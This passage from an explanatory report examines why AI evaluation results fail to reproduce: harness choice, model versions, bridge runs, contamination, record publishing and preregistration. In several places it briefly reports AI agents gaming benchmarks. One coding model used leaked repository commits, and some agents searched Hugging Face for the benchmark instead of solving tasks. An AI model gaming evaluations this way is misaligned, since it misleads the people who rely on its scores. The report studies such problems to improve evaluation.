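In the code-summary study, the conclusion changed as well as the numbers. The original researchers had proposed adding extra facts about the code to the prompt. In the re-runs, this still improved the Java summaries slightly but made the Python and PHP summaries worse. The team that re-ran the study suspects it used a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may need different prompts.

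In four of the five studies, the team had to choose the model version itself. The paper on search patterns named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its code did not, and the team used a later version. Because the team applied the old configuration to a newer model version, the 21 values that fell outside their intervals are weak evidence against the original result. The team did not have to choose a version for the log-parsing study, and its results came closest to the published ones.

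Angermeir and colleagues found no link between fixing a model version and reproducing a result, but five studies are too few to show one. Their summary table also lists the code-summary study as having fixed its version, although they write elsewhere that the study stated no version.

Counting how many published values fall inside an interval can also mislead. In the security study, one precision figure (the share of flagged programs that had a flaw) ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, so almost any published value would have passed. The log-parsing scores barely varied, so small differences counted as failures. In the clearest failures, the published values were only 0.005 to 0.055 below the re-run scores. An equivalence test with a margin set in advance would probably have passed more of the log-parsing values and fewer of the security study's.

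### Which failures an archive could have prevented

Angermeir and colleagues recorded what went wrong with the 18 papers that had seemed complete. The table sorts the main problems by what would have prevented them. Some papers appear in several rows.

| Remedy | Problem | Papers out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| A complete archived container | Missing files | 6 |
| | Unspecified or conflicting library versions | 6 |
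| | Faulty code, such as file paths that exist on only one computer | 5 |
| | Code that could not run at all | 2 |
| A fuller configuration | No exact model version in the code | 10 |
| | Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| | No temperature set | 3 |
| Neither | Retired models | 5 |
| | A retired outside service | 1 |

Twelve of the 18 papers had at least one problem that a complete container would have prevented. MORF publishes an image only after the experiment runs without errors. This rule would have caught most of these problems, since an experiment with a missing script does not finish. A container would not have fixed the two programs that did not handle errors properly, because an archived copy would crash in the same places.

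Neither remedy brings back a retired model, but retirement was a minor cause of failure in this sample. Of the 13 papers that the team could not run, three relied on retired models, and two of these also had faulty code. However, the team was working only about a year after the conferences, and models can disappear much faster than that. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that ten of its 15 models were gone about ten weeks after they were tested. The raw outputs had been kept, so the study could still be re-scored but not re-run.

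These results don't show how well a complete record made at the time of the original run would work, because every artefact that Angermeir and colleagues tested had gaps. Even the log-parsing code could not calculate one of the measures in its paper. The study also covered only OpenAI's models and two conferences, and the team's repairs may have affected some results.

Harbor is a framework for running agent benchmarks. Its developers repeated a SWE-bench Verified run from a public leaderboard, using GPT-5 mini and the same numbered release of the harness, mini-swe-agent. The original run scored 56.3%, and three runs in Harbor averaged 54.5% on the 499 tasks compared. A gap of 1.8 points between one run and an average of three is unremarkable given this benchmark's typical run-to-run variation. In another comparison, with a dated snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a fixed commit of a different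 harness, the scores were 70.0% and 68.6%. These are only two cases, and both models were still available. But the gaps are far smaller than the 30 points in the code-translation study, where the team had to guess the model version and rebuild the environment.

### Badges for reusable artefacts

Conferences already have a system for checking artefacts. The ACM's "Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable" badge is for files that reviewers found complete, working and documented well enough for others to build on.

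About a year after the conferences awarded these badges, Angermeir and colleagues found that eight papers no longer met the requirements. Four had incomplete files, three had code that did not work, and one had too little documentation. That is about half of the papers with the badge. (The team gives the total as 16, but its separate counts for the two conferences add up to 15.)

Most of the artefacts had not changed since 2024. Reviewers may therefore have missed faults that were there from the start, or the code may have stopped working because something outside it, such as a library, had changed. An archived image would help only in the second case. The ACM leaves the details of the review process to each conference.

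Three papers had only a lower badge, "Artifacts Available", which is for files that authors have archived permanently. One of their repositories had already expired, and another was incomplete. According to Angermeir and colleagues, the ACM explicitly requires a plan for permanent access to data but not to code. Depositing the code in an archive such as Zenodo would have prevented the expiry.

Papers on language models are also less likely to have a badge. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) found that 11.9% of such papers at ICSE had the reusable badge, compared with 29.1% of the conference's other papers. Angermeir and colleagues want conferences to require complete artefacts unless the data are sensitive, along with a full list of the software components. They also suggest that a program could check submissions for obvious gaps before human reviewers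 do.

### Developers' scores

Outside evaluators also re-run the benchmarks on which AI developers publish scores for their own models. These benchmarks are public more often than the code behind a typical paper, and the evaluators usually start soon after the model's release. Epoch AI reports that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science benchmark, match those from independent runs. Gaps are larger when the model uses tools.

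| Model | Benchmark | First score | Second score | Who ran it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA-Diamond | 90.1% | 90.4% | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 80.6% | 73.6% | CAISI |
| o3 | FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| o3-mini | FrontierMath | Over 32% | 11% | Epoch AI |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 | SWE-bench Verified | 81.4% | 76.2% | The developer |

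#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model is open-weight, so CAISI ran it on its own servers, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. CAISI first repeated GPQA-Diamond to check its setup, and got almost exactly the score DeepSeek reported.

On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI scored the same model 7 points lower than the published result. Two single runs of one agent on this benchmark can differ by about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The weights were the same. The GPQA-Diamond result makes a serious fault in serving them less likely, although short questions might not reveal a problem that affects only long tasks.

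The agents' configurations differed much more. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer used an internal harness with a command line and a file editor, and allowed up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context. CAISI used a general-purpose agent from Inspect and a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens. CAISI believes that differences in the system prompt, harness and token budget explain why its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Nobody has published runs that change these one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

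CAISI also describes the benchmark as having 489 tasks instead of the usual 500. This difference cannot explain the gap, because leaving out any 11 tasks would change DeepSeek's score by less than 2 points.

A few months later, CAISI did isolate the effect of one prompt. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it ran three mathematics benchmarks with a prompt published by Z.ai, the model's developer. The prompt tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. An evaluator who did not have the prompt could easily have concluded that Z.ai had exaggerated its results.

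#### o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it said the model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Gülen (2025) reports that Epoch AI tested the public version in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI's chief research officer had said the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model did much more computation per problem. OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's.

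Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap: a more powerful harness at OpenAI, more computation, and different problems. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. If the larger set contains the smaller one, the change of problems cannot explain the gap by itself. A model that solves 25% of the 180 problems solves 45, so it would score 15.5% on the 290 even if it failed all the new ones.

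The same calculation applies to o3-mini. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of over 32%, from a test in which the model could use Python, with Epoch AI's 11%. The number of problems in 32% of the smaller set is about 20% of the larger one. Epoch AI said it lacked "full insight" into OpenAI's methods. A published run record would have shown readers that the two scores measured different things.

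#### IQuest-Coder

IQuestLab, a Chinese developer, first reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for its model IQuest-Coder-V1. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developer had used outdated Docker images in which the model could look up later commits to the code it was meant to repair. Those commits can contain the human solution. IQuestLab reran the evaluation in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%.

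Here the fault was inside the container, so archiving the old images would have let anyone reproduce the 81.4% along with the leak. Transcripts would be more useful for finding the leak. IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1* page now offers the harness and the full transcripts of its SWE-bench Verified evaluation. Epoch AI deletes all later history from each container and blocks network access in its own tests, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

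### Machine learning papers without a hosted model

Research that does not depend on a company's API should be easier to repeat, since its authors can release every part of it. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested this on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They excluded papers that needed a paid API, so the sample is closer to MORF's experiments than to a test of a commercial model.

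AI agents re-ran the published results. For each paper, the researchers chose in advance one central result to reproduce, how close the agent had to come, and how much GPU time it could use. Each of four models attempted every paper once. A fifth model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the logs and files to see whether the agent had really produced the number, and its verdicts mostly agreed with those of human graders.

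| What the original authors released | Papers | Share reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

The pattern suggests that releasing more makes a result easier to reproduce, but each row covers different papers, some of which may have been harder to reproduce. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best agent overall, the difference between the top and bottom rows was too large to put down to chance, but the difference between the top two rows could have been chance.

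A failure in this experiment does not mean that the published result is wrong. The researchers left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so stronger agents would probably do better. Failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their GPU time, which suggests that more time would not have made most of them succeed. People have also done better with less help. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running project that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code.

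Some of the failures are relevant to archiving. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the right procedure and still missed the target. Without a careful human re-run, the researchers could not tell whether the agent, the random seed, the hardware or the paper was responsible. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper. An image archived from the original run would show which setting had produced the published number.

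The agents had to build their own software environments, and 24 attempts failed at that stage. Ready-made container images would have prevented many of these failures, but not all. Five of one agent's failures happened because the necessary packages did not support the ARM processors in the researchers' machines, and container images can also lack ARM support.

*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a much larger effort. Over 19 days in 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to check claims from 2,226 papers accepted at ICML. They fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%, and confirmed at least one claim in about half. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was false or disputed.

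Independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers. The participants kept 6,816 logbooks of what their agents did, so a reader can compare two teams' work on the same paper and look for the step where they diverged.

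## Using an old configuration to test a new model version

Most of those teams were checking published results. Evaluators can also use an archived configuration to test a new model, keeping the old harness, tasks and grader.

If a new model is tested with newer software than the old one, the software may account for part of an apparent improvement. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists SWE-bench scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4 scored 73.2% in the SWE-agent + tools harness, so it seems about 20 to 40 points better, depending on which of the older model's scores is used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% in SWE-agent + tools, so the gain within that harness was about 24 points, assuming the harness did not change between the two tests.

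To test Model M's successor on FixBench, the team would start the stored images, reuse harness commit `91c0d5e` and put the new model's name in the configuration. A reader could compare the two run records to confirm that the images, prompts, tools and grader were the same. If the successor scored 68.2%, the 5-point gain over Model M would have to come from the model, the way the provider serves it, or chance.

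### Settings that suit the old model

A comparison with identical software can still be unfair. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) explains that a harness can work well for one model and badly for another. Developers usually choose the harness's settings while working with the current model, and the next version may need different ones.

Suppose FixBench's file editor requires line numbers, but the successor was trained to edit files by quoting the text to be replaced. The successor may make formatting mistakes that have little to do with its ability to repair code. Or suppose the harness cuts off each reply at 8,000 tokens, but the successor often generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning before acting. Many of its replies will then end before it takes an action.

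Some old settings no longer work. The FixBench record specifies a temperature of 1, but several recent models do not accept a temperature, so the team would have to remove it. An old API format may still work but not support everything a new model can do. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API, and that Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible endpoint offers only some of Anthropic's features. Re-applying a configuration often requires a few edits, and the new record should list them all.

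The harness affects some models much more than others. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on 156 cases about banking conduct rules. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four in a harness with a reviewer (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's policy (82.1%). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash showed no detectable harness effect. The evidence that harness effects differed between models was only suggestive overall (p = 0.07), but *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the harness can reverse the order of models on a benchmark. In the flight-delay experiment, moving to a larger model helped one agent nearly three times as much as another.

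The model usually matters more than the harness, though. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated both effects across many benchmarks, adjusting for difficulty. The best and worst models differed by 45 points, and the best and worst harnesses by 9. But 9 points is more than many new model versions gain. The calculation also gives each harness the same effect on every model, so it cannot show whether a harness helps one model and holds back another.

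### ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, created by the nonprofit ARC Prize. A model must work out the rules and the goal by trying actions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, and 100% means matching the human standard on every level.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one harness and 70.3% in another, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize calls them the Provider Adapter and Standard harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward notes they select. The Provider Adapter uses each company's own features for managing long conversations.

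According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, written in September about an earlier version, the Provider Adapter preserves the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models between requests. It also uses *compaction*, which shortens a long conversation while trying to keep what matters.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows why retained reasoning and compaction help. In July, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Each game screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so the model could see only about 40 screens. With both features enabled, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output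 tokens.

OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger gap. At maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, so extra reasoning helped much more in the Standard harness. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for the best Standard run, so more computation does not explain the adapter's higher scores.

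The harness also changed which model came first in November.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and does not name the harness. It is presumably the adapted score, since Fable 5.2's standard score is much lower. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences in the last column may be due to chance.

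The same page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in the Standard harness and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the Provider Adapter. The 92-point difference over two months therefore reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model. In the Standard harness, the gain was about 55 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that the harness raised the score, but its headline understates the model's contribution.

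### Fixed or adapted harnesses

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it lets it compare companies consistently. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games without special help.

A harness adapted to a benchmark can raise scores so much that the differences between models disappear. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games in this harness, compared with 13.33% in the official one. Some of the gain came from taking games that scored below 80, replaying them at a higher reasoning effort and keeping the better result. Because GPT-5.6 Sol already scores 95% in this harness, an evaluator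 could learn little about its successor by reusing the same configuration.

Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks *hill-climbing*, which means adjusting it until the benchmark score goes up. Even an honest search for the best harness inflates the result. If a model does equally well in seven harnesses and the evaluator runs each once, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this by using some tasks to choose the harness and others to measure the score. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in seven harnesses, used held-out tasks in this way to measure the benefit of choosing a harness for each model.

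People who favour adapted harnesses reply that a shared interface is not neutral if it removes something a model was trained to use. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a conversation, and ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex work that way. A test that discards the reasoning measures a version of the model that few customers use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style API without features that Claude's API already had. If it had, the shared interface put some companies' models at a disadvantage.

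An unsuitable harness can also make a model look less capable than it is, which is a serious problem in safety testing. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. A regulator who saw only the lower score would underestimate what people could already do with a product on sale.

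But a company's own harness is not always the best one for its model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product did better than METR's default harnesses with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *Finding the Right Fit* compared 66 configurations and found that the advantage of a company's own harness depended on the setting. Evaluators therefore have to search for a good harness. They can never be sure that a better one doesn't exist, so an adapted score shows only that a model can do at least that well.

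The two kinds of test are useful for different decisions. A business that wants to replace the model inside an agent it has already built should test the old and new models in that agent. A business choosing between complete products, or a regulator worried about what a model could do, needs scores from harnesses that suit each model. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and has promised to label them on its leaderboard.

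Either kind of score needs a full run record. For a fixed-harness comparison, readers must be able to check that the software stayed the same and see any edits that a new API required. For an adapted one, they also need to know who adapted the harness, how many versions they tried and which tasks they used. Parts of the record may be unavailable. ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that OpenAI's API preserves between requests, so its transcripts lack part of what the model received, although its replays still let people check the model's actions.

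### Bridge runs

Evaluators eventually have to update their harnesses. If they change the model at the same time, they cannot tell how much of the change in score comes from each. *Bridge runs* separate the two effects by testing the old and new models under both the old and new configurations.

Suppose the FixBench team does this with Model M and its successor and gets these invented scores:

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the new harness |
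|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 63.2% | 66.2% | 3 points |
| Successor | 68.2% | 79.2% | 11 points |
| Gain from the successor | 5 points | 13 points | |

With only the first and last scores, the team would see a gain of 16 points. The table separates it into three parts:

- **Model:** the successor adds 5 points in the old harness.
- **Harness:** the new harness adds 3 points for Model M.
- **Interaction:** the remaining 8 points appear only when the successor runs in the new harness. This is the difference between its two gains over Model M (13 − 5).

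The new model may, for example, make better use of a tool that only the new harness offers, so crediting all 8 points to either the model or the harness would be misleading.

Some researchers calculate these effects differently. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models and harnesses on medical tasks, measures them from the overall average, which is 69.2% here. The successor averages 4.5 points above that, and the new harness 3.5 points. Adding both to the overall average predicts 77.2% for the successor in the new harness. The actual score is 2 points higher, so by this method the interaction is 2 points instead of 8. Papers should therefore state which formula they used.

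The result of the *MedicalHarness* formula also depends on which models the evaluator includes. *Harness-Bench* calculated its interactions in the same way and found that GLM-5.3-Flash scored 4.62 points higher in a harness called Goose than expected from the averages. Leaving out one other model, Qwen3.8, reduced this difference to 1.92 points.

An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines four scores, which makes its standard deviation twice that of a single score. FixBench scores have a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.63 points, so the 8-point interaction has a 95% interval of roughly 5.5 to 10.5 points. With the 1.5-point standard deviation typical of SWE-bench Verified, the interval would be about 2 to 14. The team should re-run Model M in the old harness instead of relying only on the archived 63.2%, because the provider may have changed how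 it serves the model.

ARC Prize has published three of the four scores needed to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The missing score is for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's score of 38.3% is the closest substitute, but it comes from the public games, whereas the other scores come from a set that ARC Prize keeps mostly private. It is hard to adjust for this difference because ARC Prize expects models to do better on the private set, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it and 13.3% on the public games in the official harness.

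### How METR changed its tasks and software

METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time people take to complete it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR expanded the evaluation's set of tasks from 170 to 228 and replaced Vivaria, its own evaluation software, with Inspect.

To separate the two changes, METR used both programs to run five models on the old tasks and three of those models on the new tasks. The table gives the estimated time horizons in minutes.

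| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | Not reported | Not reported |

On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. METR thinks these models were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts. On the new tasks, the software made little difference to any of the three models. METR concludes that the new tasks and random noise explain most of the changes in its estimates.

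METR could not have converted its old results with a single correction factor. On the old tasks, moving to Inspect lowered the estimate for o3 by 17% and raised the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 34%. The intervals around these estimates are wide, so chance may explain some of the difference.

Re-estimating the older models greatly changed measured progress. With the old tasks and software, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, about 16 times as long. With the new ones, the estimates were 3.6 and 214 minutes, a ratio of 59. If METR had re-estimated only GPT-5, the ratio would have been 25, which matches neither version of the evaluation. For models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days.

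### When the old model is gone

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Of the rest, some were no longer available, and others were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend much. Very old models such as GPT-3 would have needed major changes to the harness's tool-calling system. METR ran two models on the new tasks with Vivaria before their providers withdrew them, so it has no Inspect results for those two.

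METR joined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new estimates. The combined trend still doubles about every 196 days. This is reassuring about the long-term trend, but it does not show how those three models would have done on the new tasks.

Suppose Model M's provider retires it before the FixBench team can run it in the new harness. The team still has the archived 63.2% and can run the successor in both harnesses. If the team assumes that the new harness would have raised both models' scores equally, it will add the successor's 11-point gain from switching harnesses to 63.2% and estimate Model M's missing score as 74.2%. The successor will then appear to lead by 5 points in the new harness, when its true lead is 13. The archive can't reveal this error because Model M never ran in the new harness.

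A new grader causes less trouble, because the team can re-score Model M's stored code with the new tests. But the team cannot use the old transcripts to find out what Model M would have done with a new prompt, tool or context rule.

The best time for bridge runs is therefore while the old model is still available, ideally as soon as the provider announces a shutdown date. Evaluators can also store an open-weight model and run it in every new version of the harness. This shows how each update changes the stored model's results, though the same update might have affected a retired model differently.

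## Publishing records: secrecy, cost and selective reporting

An outsider can use an archived configuration only if the evaluator lets them see it. Publishing everything would be the simplest approach, but it risks *contamination*, where later scores partly measure memory or search skills. A complete FixBench record contains all 500 tasks, the tests that mark them and 948 pieces of code that passed. Developers may collect those files with the rest of the web when they train their next models, and agents with web access may find them during an evaluation.

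### Agents that find the answers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, gave six sets of medical questions to Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that searches the web, and checked its logs for pages that contained both a question and its answer. On MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, the agent opened such a page for nearly a quarter of the questions. In a group of 324 of these questions, it got 97.5% right. It got 84.4% right when its searches returned only links to sites that host exam questions or datasets.

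The commercial agent Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set, MedQA.

Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4%. The estimate rests on the assumption that leaked questions are as hard as the others, but questions copied by many sites may be easier or more familiar to the model. On the newer MedXpertQA, the agent found the answers to only about 1% of the questions.

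The leaks came from places such as exam-preparation sites and dataset hosts, so this study does not show that a published run record has spoiled a benchmark. But a run record would also put each task next to a worked solution, and agents do look for such pages. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a public comparison of agents known as HAL, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, instead of solving the task.

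Evaluators can limit the damage by publishing only some of the tasks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends keeping a large share of the test private and using it as a control. Suppose the FixBench team publishes the records for 100 randomly chosen tasks and withholds the other 400. If a later model scores 85% on the public tasks and 68% on the private ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the team should trust the 68%.

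### What outsiders can check

The team could delay the release until it retires the benchmark. Outsiders would have to take the scores on trust until then, and the model might be gone by the time they could check. The GPT-5 snapshot, for example, will last only 16 months, so a record published after two years would let them re-score the outputs but not re-run the model. If the team publishes the digest of its manifest at the start, readers can at least confirm later that nobody changed the files.

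HAL encrypts its logs instead. It has put 380 archives on Hugging Face, and anyone can open them with a script and a fixed passphrase from its website. This keeps the readable text out of search results and ordinary web scrapes, but it would not stop a determined developer, or perhaps an agent that can run code, from decrypting the logs.

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) used these archives to check HAL's results without running any agents. On an airline customer-service benchmark, HAL's general-purpose agent had scored 13 points below an agent built for the benchmark. The grader ran only if the agent called a closing tool or the simulated customer sent a stop signal. The general-purpose agent often sent a final message and quit, so the grader assessed only 51% of its trials, and HAL recorded the rest as failures.

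Liu replayed the agent's recorded actions and graded the missing trials. The agent's score rose from 30% to 43% on the 41 tasks that involved the database, which closed the gap. Much of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, the score rose only from 28% to 33%.

Liu also found that HAL had counted some model calls twice, which made its reported costs 36.5% too high across 133 runs. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings to the website, but by early November they had not corrected the numbers. Digests alone would not have exposed these errors, because the files were exactly as HAL had stored them.

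Another option is to publish the digests and restrict the files. The FixBench team would put its manifest online and give the tasks and transcripts only to approved auditors. Any reader could count the trials, and an auditor could re-score them and confirm that the files were the originals. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes a format for such releases in which the team states what it has withheld and why. The main weakness is that the team could refuse access to its critics, so someone else should choose the auditors.

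Digests of very short files can also reveal their contents. If a file contains only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, anyone can compute the digests of A, B, C and D and see which matches. The team can prevent this by adding a long random string to each file before computing its digest, and keeping the string secret.

The last option is to keep the tests on a platform and let outsiders submit programs, as MORF did with student data. Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, works this way. In contests such as ARC Prize's, Kaggle runs entrants' code without internet access on tasks they never see. As on MORF, the code cannot call a hosted model. To test a hosted model on private tasks, an evaluator has to send the tasks to the provider and trust it not to train on them.

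Outsiders can compare configurations fairly on such a platform, but they cannot inspect the tasks or the grading, so only the operator could find an error like HAL's. Operators also limit submissions, because an entrant could otherwise work out the correct answers by changing one at a time and checking whether the score goes up.

| Remedy | Can outsiders re-score? | Can outsiders re-run? | Main weakness |
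|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Yes, after the release | Only if the model still exists | Errors stay hidden until the release |
| Encrypted logs with a public passphrase | Yes | If the archive holds the configuration and the model still exists | Anyone can decrypt the tasks |
| Public digests, restricted files | Approved auditors only | Approved auditors only, while the model exists | The evaluator may choose friendly auditors |
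| Platform with a private test | No | Yes, if the platform can run the model | Only the operator can find grading errors |

For a benchmark that people still use, publishing the files' digests but restricting access to the files themselves seems the best compromise. Independent auditors can then find mistakes without the answers being released to everyone.

### The cost of storing and repeating runs

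Storing run records is cheap. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka published the score of every run in their flight-delay experiment and most of the programs the agents wrote, but left out 43 GB of logs and container state. That is about 74 MB per run if it covers all 584 runs. The whole collection would fit within Zenodo's default limit for one record, and storing it commercially would cost about $15 a year at an assumed 3 cents per gigabyte per month.

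Preparing the files probably costs more than storing them, because someone has to check them for passwords, personal data and copyrighted text. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) argues for automatic logging of all research by agents but accepts that detailed logs take up storage and raise privacy concerns when the data are sensitive.

Repeating the runs is far more expensive. HAL's first round ran 21,730 trials of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or just under $2 per trial. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of HAL's benchmarks at about $800, and the total for 242 runs at about $46,000. The double counting may have inflated these figures. If the 36.5% error applied to all 242 runs, the true total would be about $34,000.

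Larger studies cost even more. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a study of harnesses for agents that control robots, used model calls worth over $120,000 at list prices and more than 28,000 GPU hours.

The choice of model can matter more than the number of runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated what the 312 runs in their second stage would cost if other models had used the same number of tokens:

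| Model | Cost of 312 runs at list prices |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, as tested | $244 |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,718 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $9,939 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | $60,385 |

Another model would write a different amount of text, so these figures are only rough guides. Discounts for text the provider has already processed could also cut the Claude figure to about $2,400. Even so, a student might be able to afford to repeat the experiment on the cheapest models but could not on the most expensive.

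The person who doubts a score usually has to pay to check it. It would be fairer for developers to pay when they use a score to sell a model, since one more run costs little compared with building the model. They could pay to store the record and to have an independent evaluator repeat the run once. A conference, standards body or government agency should choose the evaluator, because one who depends on the developer for work has a reason to be lenient. Academic teams have less money, so their funders would have to include these costs in research grants.

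### Runs that nobody publishes

A complete record of one run does not show how many other runs the developer made. Suppose a developer runs an agent 20 times on a benchmark with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, then publishes only the best run. On average, the published score will be about 2.8 points too high. The record of that run could still be accurate in every detail, and anyone who re-scored it would get the published number.

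MORF's rule of publishing the image of every error-free experiment stopped researchers from hiding the code behind a disappointing result. This safeguard was only partial, because an experiment that crashed left no public image. In an AI evaluation, a crash may be part of the result, for example if an agent runs out of memory. An archive that keeps only error-free runs would make such an agent look more reliable than it is.

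Failed trials often disappear from published scores too. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported the number of failed or skipped trials next to the score, and most dropped at least some failures without showing a count. Masters and colleagues want each score to come with a *drops manifest*, a list of everything the calculation left out. The manifest would reveal trials missing from a published run, but not a whole run that the team didn't publish.

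A team can also choose its scoring rule after seeing the results. When Masters and colleagues re-scored stored outputs from MLE-bench, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of a pass and 13.3% under another. To prevent this, the team would have to commit to its rule in advance.

### Registering a run before its result

In medicine and psychology, researchers often *preregister* a study by publishing the plan before they collect the data. An AI evaluator could register the configuration, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the reasons for excluding a trial. The registry should then list every run and show which ones failed or never produced a result.

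*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because nothing else discourages people from trying prompts until one gives the result they want. Some researchers disagree and think it is pointless when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. The paper recommends that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering.

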